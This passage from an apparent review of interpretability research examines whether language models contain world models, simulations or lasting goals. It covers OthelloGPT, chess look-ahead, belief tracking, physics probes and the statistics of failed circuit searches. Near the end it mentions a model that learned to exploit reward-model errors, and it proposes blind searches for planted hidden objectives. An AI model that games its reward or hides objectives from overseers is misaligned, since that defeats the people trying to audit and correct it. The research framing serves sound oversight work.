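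OthelloGPT could instead use many small rules to track the board and find legal moves. Neuron L1N421, for example, becomes active if the latest move is A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. It does not respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and later layers correct the result when it is sometimes wrong. Neurons in the middle and late layers respond to arrangements that make a particular move legal. Researchers matched about three-quarters of the game's 1,036 such arrangements almost perfectly to neurons in three of these layers. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) searches for such neurons with decision trees, which describe each neuron as a series of yes-or-no questions about the board.

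The idea that OthelloGPT tracks the board with local rules resembles the bag of heuristics that some researchers propose for arithmetic. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* offers mild evidence against this idea. The paper proposes that attention layers copy each piece's colour from earlier moves, so the network would need to compute only the changes. This is closer to an ordinary update rule, but the proposed circuit is a rough approximation, and the paper doesn't explain how the MLP layers determine which pieces flip. Both ideas could be partly right if attention heads copy an incomplete version of the board and local rules then correct it.

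Causal simulation doesn't require a short formula, so a collection of local rules can still be an update rule if it gives the right answers. But rules tied to particular squares, unlike a general rule for flipping pieces, wouldn't carry over to a larger board.

Attention heads help track which squares are occupied. In the first layer, one is a previous-token head that marks the square of the previous move as occupied, and another does the same for the move before that.

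### Looking ahead in chess and mazes

Othello-GPT only has to list the legal moves, but choosing a good move often depends on what would happen afterwards. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. The researchers switched off the program's usual search through possible moves, so the network had to choose a move in a single pass.

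They used puzzles in which the best first move depends on the opponent's reply and the player's second move. Activation patching showed that the destination square of the player's second move had an unusually large effect on the choice of the first. One attention head, L12H12, carried information from that square back to the square of the first move. In positions where the network had found a single best line, a probe predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy. In later work on the same network, Cruz (2025) found signs that it looks ahead up to seven moves and considers more than one line.

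This is strong evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them, but weaker evidence of simulation. The network receives the current board as input, so it doesn't have to work out the present state. It could also represent the next good move without representing the whole board after that move. Researchers could test whether it represents that board by checking whether it represents the right consequences of a bad move it would never choose.

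Attention heads can help a transformer build an internal map of a maze. Spies and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, trained transformers on lists of connections between neighbouring squares, followed by a start and a target. Heads in an early layer brought together the two ends of each connection, and the researchers found features that represented individual connections. Activating a feature made the network choose its path as if that connection existed. Suppressing a feature had a less reliable effect, perhaps because the network also stored the connection elsewhere.

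The networks could also use more connections than any training maze contained when the researchers added the extra ones by activating features, but they failed when the prompt listed the same connections. So the part that finds a path generalised better than the part that reads the maze. The network's map affects the path, unlike the mostly inert grid of words. But the maze never changes, so these experiments don't test an update rule. The Sokoban network described earlier is closer to causal simulation in that respect because its boxes move, although its channels represent planned moves rather than the board after each move.

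### Causal structures and beliefs in text

Some heads select among possible causal structures. In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) trained small attention-only transformers on sequences in which each token depends on the one k places back. The lag, k, differs between sequences, but the probabilities linking the two tokens stay the same, so the model has to infer the lag from each sequence.

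Suppose there are only two letters, A and B, and each letter repeats the one k places back with probability 0.9, where k is the lag. After A B A B A B, the model can check how well each lag explains the last four letters. With a lag of 2, all four match the letters they depend on, so their probability is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. With a lag of 1, none match, so the probability is 0.1⁴, or 0.0001. A lag of 2 is far more likely to produce this sequence, so the next letter is probably A. The trained heads do something equivalent by adding up the evidence for each lag, selecting the best one and copying the token at that distance. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that with enough text, a three-layer version of this mechanism chooses the lag that makes the sequence most probable.

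This goes beyond plain induction, which only matches the current token. The heads do select a causal structure, in the sense of which token produces which, but they select it from a set that appeared in training, based on how well it fits the observed text. That works here because each structure in the set predicts different sequences. It wouldn't work for the barometer and the storm, where two structures can fit the same observations and only an intervention can distinguish them.

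In *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas discusses an old example of a story in which Janet wants to buy Jack a top, and Penny objects that he already has one. To continue the story sensibly, a model needs to keep track of what Jack has. It may also have to track what each character believes, since characters can be wrong about such facts.

Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied this in large Llama-3 models. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and a question asks what one of them believes a container holds. If Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, the model works roughly like this:

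1. It labels the characters, containers and drinks by their order of appearance, for example Bob as the first character and beer as the first drink.
2. At "beer", it stores the labels of the character and container that go with it.
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, attention uses their labels to find the matching entry and retrieve the label of the drink.
4. Attention then uses that label as a pointer and retrieves the word "beer".

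The researchers call each such retrieval a "lookback". If the story also mentions that Carla can see Bob, the model creates another label for this relation and uses it to update Carla's beliefs with what Bob did. Swapping the labels between stories changed the answers as this account predicts, which is causal evidence for it.

These lookbacks resemble induction because an earlier step stores information and a later head finds it by matching. They meet the first requirement well, and the rule about who can see whom is a small update rule. But the story states every event, so the model can track what happened and who saw it without having to work out what would happen next if a character did something else.

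### Motion, energy and gravity

Physics provides a stricter test because the correct update rule is known. Song, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, gave the language model Qwen3-14B the positions over time of three masses connected by springs, written as numbers. The model had to continue the positions of the third mass. Its forecasts improved as the history grew from 32 to 512 time steps, and some coordinates of its residual stream correlated more strongly with the system's energy.

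Energy never appears in the prompt, so the model would have to compute it. But if the springs lose no energy, the total is constant within each run and differs only between runs. A coordinate that tracks how widely the masses swing would therefore also correlate with energy. Song and colleagues estimated from gradients that the directions most strongly related to energy also contributed more to the predicted numbers. This makes the signal more likely to matter, but they would need an intervention to show that the model uses it as energy.

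Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, ran such interventions on networks trained to predict physical systems. For a pendulum, a linear probe recovered the energy from the network's hidden vector h almost perfectly (R² = 1.00). They then replaced the part of h that encodes energy with the corresponding part from another state of the pendulum:

h′ = h + û (û · h_other − û · h)

Here û is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. If the network used the energy, its prediction should change with the energy. The correlation between the two changes was −0.01, so the network represented the energy but didn't use it to predict the next state.

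When Liao and Cao trained a new output on the same vectors to predict how far the pendulum would swing, the correlation rose to +0.97. Only the added output learned to use the energy, and the original network stayed the same, although they describe this as the objective making the energy matter. Their broader result is more informative. Among models from which a probe could read the right quantity perfectly, the measure of actual use predicted accuracy on unfamiliar data, with a correlation of 0.97. The probe scores couldn't predict accuracy because they were the same for all of these models.

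A network may simulate the pendulum correctly without computing its energy. The pendulum's angle, speed and the force on it are enough to compute the next state, and energy follows from the motion. Testing whether the network computes energy can therefore miss a good simulation, and testing for the force law is more direct.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for that law in a transformer trained on planetary orbits. MIT explains the background in *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025). Johannes Kepler's laws predicted where the planets would appear, but Isaac Newton's also applied to cannonballs, tides and satellites. Newton's law gives the force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

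F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

Unlike a description of the usual orbits, this law would still give the new motion if someone doubled the sun's mass or fired a rocket on a planet.

The transformer predicted positions along the orbits accurately. Vafa and colleagues then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet and searched for formulas that fitted its answers. The formulas looked nothing like Newton's law and varied with the sample of solar systems. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf call this the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation in *From Observation to Insight* (2026).

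The result shows that the network had no force law it could readily apply to a new task. It could still have had an equivalent rule in another form, just as a pendulum simulation can be correct even if it ignores energy. According to Song and colleagues, a follow-up study suggested that a few simple built-in assumptions can bring such models closer to a faithful world model.

### Scores on the three requirements

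| Case | Represented state | Update rule | Right under interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of words | Present, mostly inert in new tasks | None needed, since copying is enough | Not tested; new rules on the grid mostly fail |
| Standard Othello | Present and used | Partly understood, perhaps many local rules | Yes, for the next move after an edit |
| Chess | Future moves present and used | Partial: a head links successive moves | Unclear for moves the network wouldn't choose |
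| Mazes | Present and used | Not tested, since mazes don't change | Good for added connections, weaker for removed ones |
| Selective induction | The inferred lag | Learned in training | Lag chosen from observations alone |
| Characters' beliefs | Present and used | Limited to who sees what | Good for swapped labels, within simple stories |
| Springs | Correlates with energy | Unknown | Not tested |
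| Pendulum | Energy present but unused | Predicts motion, form unknown | Changing the energy has no effect |
| Planetary orbits | Enough to predict positions | No sign of Newton's law | Not tested directly; fails to recover the force |

Othello-GPT comes closest to causal simulation, but an edit to its internal board lasts for only one prediction. When the next move arrives, the network computes the board again from the list of moves, which doesn't include the change. Brodjian and colleagues could make an edit persist over several moves only by rewriting the move history as well. In a full simulation, the network would compute the next board from the changed one.

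## Whether the lack of a finding shows the lack of a mechanism

The evidence for goals and causal simulation inside language models is thin, and the clearest examples come from small networks trained on a single game or puzzle. A sceptic could take this as a fact about the models themselves:

1. The attention heads that researchers understand well do simple things, such as copying a name or finding an earlier occurrence of a token.
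2. If models had circuits for lasting goals or rich simulations, researchers would have found them by now.
3. So models probably don't have such circuits.

### How much a failed search can show

A failed search is evidence that there is nothing to find, but only to the extent that the search would otherwise have succeeded. Suppose a model contains a certain circuit with probability p, and a search would detect the circuit with probability d if it were there. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to

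p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If a mechanism is initially judged 50% likely to exist, failing to find it with a search that would detect it 90% of the time lowers that probability to 9%. If the search would detect it only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to 44%.

The sceptic can also argue that p should be low from the start, because attributing a goal to a system takes positive evidence. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, the philosophers Millière and Buckner (2024) list three conditions that mainstream theories set for saying a network represents something. Its activity must carry the information, the information must influence behaviour in a way that matters for the task, and the network must be able to misrepresent it. They compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples, which can be done even though the pond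 doesn't represent the word.

This is a fair demand, and it applies to goals at least as much as to other representations. We shouldn't credit a model with a lasting objective just because nobody has ruled one out. But a sceptic who starts from p = 0.1 and relies on a search with d = 0.2 ends up at 8%, so the conclusion comes almost entirely from the starting assumption. The lack of findings is strong evidence only if d is high.

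### What researchers have searched

Most circuit studies use short prompts and explain the prediction of one token. The circuit for finding "Mary" covers sentences built from a few templates, the studies of addition in pretrained models mostly cover one-token answers, and the work on rhyme covers a line of verse. A lasting objective would show up as the same internal state active in many different situations. An experiment with one template can't distinguish such an objective from a mechanism specific to that template.

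The studies also cover a narrow range of models. Nearly all use open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and Ameisen and colleagues developed attribution graphs on simple behaviours of an 18-layer model. In 2024, Millière and Buckner described causal evidence on the most capable models of the time, such as GPT-4, as "sorely lacking". One reason was that companies don't release these models' weights.

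Researchers also tend to find what they know how to describe. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out that people understood how a small transformer does modular addition (adding that wraps around, as on a clock) only in retrospect, even though the task is very simple. They also argue that networks don't divide naturally into heads, neurons and layers. A goal spread over many components wouldn't appear as a "goal head", however carefully researchers examined each head.

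Trott notes that induction heads work directly on tokens. Heads whose function is harder to describe in terms of tokens would be harder to identify, so the known heads are probably simpler than the rest. Their simplicity is therefore less informative about what other heads do.

Some negative results are much stronger. Jacopin replaced the newline's vectors at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, and the rhyme hardly ever changed. If the model had relied on a rhyme plan stored there, in any format, this test would have detected it. But the result covers only one position and one kind of plan in a small model. No comparable test exists for lasting goals, because nobody knows which vectors to replace.

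### What attribution graphs leave out

Attribution graphs are the best tool for an open-ended search because researchers don't have to guess the mechanism in advance. But the original graphs take the attention weights as given, and Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the graphs useless for many prompts. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong arrow from the first "Sally" to the prediction, which shows that the model copied the name but not why it attended to that word.

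This gap could easily cause us to miss a goal. If an agent has to find a key, its goal might work mainly by making heads attend to any mention of keys. The graph would then show information about the key arriving, but not why the heads selected it.

Kamath and colleagues partly repaired this by splitting up the attention score. If the vectors at the two positions are sums of features, the score is also a sum, with one term for each pair of features:

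score = Σ (query feature)ᵀ W_QK (key feature) + terms for biases and errors

For "Sally", the largest terms showed that the heads attended to names in general and, separately, to the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of 3% to 10% of the heads, the model predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally".

The improved method also revealed heads that do something more complex than copying. When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, "concordance heads" attend from the colour to "banana" if the two fit, and "discordance heads" do so if they clash. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first works out the banana's colour and then compares it with the one in the question. Replacing "yellow" features with a "red" one in the queries switched the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed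 to distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23 without the model calculating the sum first. These heads were already in Haiku but did not appear in the earlier graphs, which is direct evidence that a failure to find a mechanism can be due more to the method than to the model.

Positions compete for attention, so a full explanation of where a head attends also has to cover why it didn't attend elsewhere. Researchers still have to search for such inhibitory effects by hand. Kamath and colleagues found that, in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, heads attend to the option marked by a "correct answer" feature. They couldn't fully trace how the model identified 1945 as correct, because part of the signal ran through activity that their features don't capture.

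Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. Their method, ACC++, identifies the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend from one token to another. It needs only one run of the model and doesn't replace any of the model's parts. This removes one source of error, though each circuit is still specific to one prompt.

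It is hard to say how often these methods succeed. According to Knowledge Atlas, a website that summarises research, the original graphs gave satisfying insight on about 25% of prompts, and they are harder to read when a feature's role is to prevent an output. Both points matter when searching for goals, because goals may affect behaviour by ruling out actions, and the prompts that give clear graphs may well be those with the simplest mechanisms.

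### Simple parts and complex wholes

Even if every head were simple, the model as a whole might not be. A computer can run complex programs even though each of its logic gates performs only a simple operation and no single gate contains the program.

Millière and Buckner argue that induction heads already supply variables, one ingredient of a program. The previous-token head stores a token, whichever it is, in a particular part of the vector, and a separate head uses it later, much as a program saves a value under a name and looks it up later. Variables would be useful for both goals and simulation, because a rule such as "if X falls, the next domino falls too" has to work for any X.

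Other work also supports the idea that heads can be combined. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) compare attention to the way a computer addresses its memory, since information at one position can direct a head to another. They also cite studies in which the same circuits reappeared in different tasks and languages. Researchers can also write programs in a language called RASP and compile them into a transformer's weights.

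None of this shows that training builds such programs. A person designs a RASP program, but training keeps whatever lowers the prediction error, and a shortcut is often enough for that. Millière and Buckner think a language model will acquire a world model only if its training text contains enough information about the world and the pressure to predict well is strong enough to make it use that information, and they don't think either condition is guaranteed. Griffiths and colleagues note that the name-finding circuit breaks when the syntax changes slightly, which we wouldn't expect from a general program with a variable for the recipient. They suspect that neural networks fall somewhere between implementing symbolic programs and working completely differently.

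The transformer that finds paths through trees shows that trained heads sometimes combine into a longer procedure. But researchers trained it only on that task, so it had few shortcuts available. The composition argument therefore shows that a model with simple heads need not be simple, but it gives us no reason to believe that any particular model has complex goals.

### State kept in written reasoning

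A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it produces one token. Because the number of layers is fixed, a single pass can chain only a limited number of dependent steps. A model can get past this limit by writing out its reasoning. If it writes "the parser works, so check the cache next", it can read that sentence in every later pass. Each pass then only has to find the current aim in the text, take one small step and write down the result.

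Heads that retrieve and match tokens could find much of what the model needs in the earlier text. Someone who examined one pass at a time might describe every head correctly and still miss the goal, because the goal depends on a loop in which the model writes text and then reads it. The experiments on GPT-OSS-20B are consistent with this, since inserting different reasoning changed the model's move much more reliably than steering its activations did. However, later tokens can also use the vectors at earlier tokens, so a model may carry more information forward than the words express.

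This possibility weakens the sceptic's argument about stated goals much more than the argument about lasting objectives. An aim that exists only in the text disappears with the text, so an objective that lasts from one conversation to the next must have some basis in the weights or in notes that the model can read again.

### A theorem about capable agents

Another argument starts from behaviour. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The paper defines this model exactly, as an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, although *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous".

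The theorem has these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the complete state and doesn't choose at random.
- For every goal with up to n subgoals in sequence, including either-or goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

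The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a lever opens a gate 70% of the time. The agent can press button A, and then succeeds if ten pulls of the lever open the gate at most k times. Or it can press button B, and then succeeds if they open it more than k times. For k = 6, the better choice is B, with a 65% chance of success. For k = 7, it is A, with a 62% chance. An agent that switches at 7 has shown by its choices that the gate opens about seven times in ten. Richens and colleagues proved that the error of such an estimate is at most

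√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability. With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.07 for goals with 101 steps and 0.007 for goals with 10,001 steps. So an agent that handles long goals must have an accurate model, even if it often fails.

Real agents don't meet these conditions exactly, so Richens and colleagues also tested agents that failed completely at some goals, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The model they recovered was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random, and proved that a smaller range of goals is enough. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) considers general agents that are better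 at some things than others, and gives guarantees for individual transitions instead of the whole environment. That seems closer to a language model's situation.

The theorem is a reason to expect predictive knowledge in capable agents, whether or not anyone has found the circuit. But it doesn't determine what form this knowledge takes. A huge table listing the best action for every goal would satisfy the theorem without representing a state or updating it. Richens and colleagues say their result doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan.

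The theorem also doesn't guarantee full causal knowledge. If two things change in the same step, as a barometer and the weather might, an agent can predict both perfectly without knowing which causes which. According to Richens and colleagues, an agent needs this knowledge to adapt to changed environments, but not to pursue new goals in the same one. They also proved that an agent's behaviour gives no information about the environment's transition probabilities if the agent pursues only immediate outcomes. The guarantee therefore depends on success at multi-step goals, which skill at predicting the next token doesn't establish. The goals in the theorem come from outside the agent, so the theorem doesn't support the claim that an agent has goals of its own.

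### Day-long tasks and one-token explanations

Current models succeed at long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports times of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks. The figure was about an hour in March 2025.

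The 27-hour figure is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the speed of improvement hardly depends on how one treats the human times. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people who set those times were unusually fast or slow. Even if 27 hours were too high by that factor, the horizon would still be almost 12 hours.

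The mechanisms that researchers have traced to particular heads explain how a model produces a word, a sum or a line of verse. An agent that writes 10,000 tokens during a task goes through 10,000 forward passes, and the circuit that predicts "Mary" explains only one such pass. No study has explained a whole task of the kind METR uses.

This gap is a problem for the claim that researchers would have found complex circuits by now. Nobody has found a circuit for repairing large programs either, so the same reasoning would imply that models can't repair them, but they do. The sceptic can answer that finished programs are evidence of programming ability, and that we have no such evidence for lasting goals. That is a good answer, but it relies on the models' behaviour rather than on the failure to find a circuit.

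Long tasks provide some positive evidence of another kind. To finish one, a model has to keep working towards a stated aim and correct its mistakes, and it usually has to anticipate some effects of its actions. It could do this by repeatedly retrieving the instructions and applying many local rules, or with a much richer internal simulation. We can't tell which from success alone. Success is even weaker evidence that the model has an objective it would pursue without instructions.

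### How the field judges its own coverage

Reviews of the field don't support a high value of d. Sharkey and colleagues, from many laboratories and universities, wrote in a 2025 review that mechanistic interpretability has "considerable distance to cover" before it makes satisfactory progress towards most of its goals. In late 2026, Barez and colleagues described an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it. They warned that the gap could widen as models grow, and that models may develop forms of reasoning nobody can yet trace.

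Trott adds that researchers have no agreed way to decide which models are representative of language models in general. Even a complete search of GPT-2 would therefore leave it unclear how far the result applied to other models.

Researchers could measure d instead of guessing it. They could train various objectives into some models but not others, then ask people who don't know which models are which to search for the objectives. The model that learned to exploit errors in reward models is a start, though planted objectives may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own. If blind searches found nine out of ten planted objectives, including subtle ones, finding nothing in an ordinary model would be much stronger evidence than it is now.
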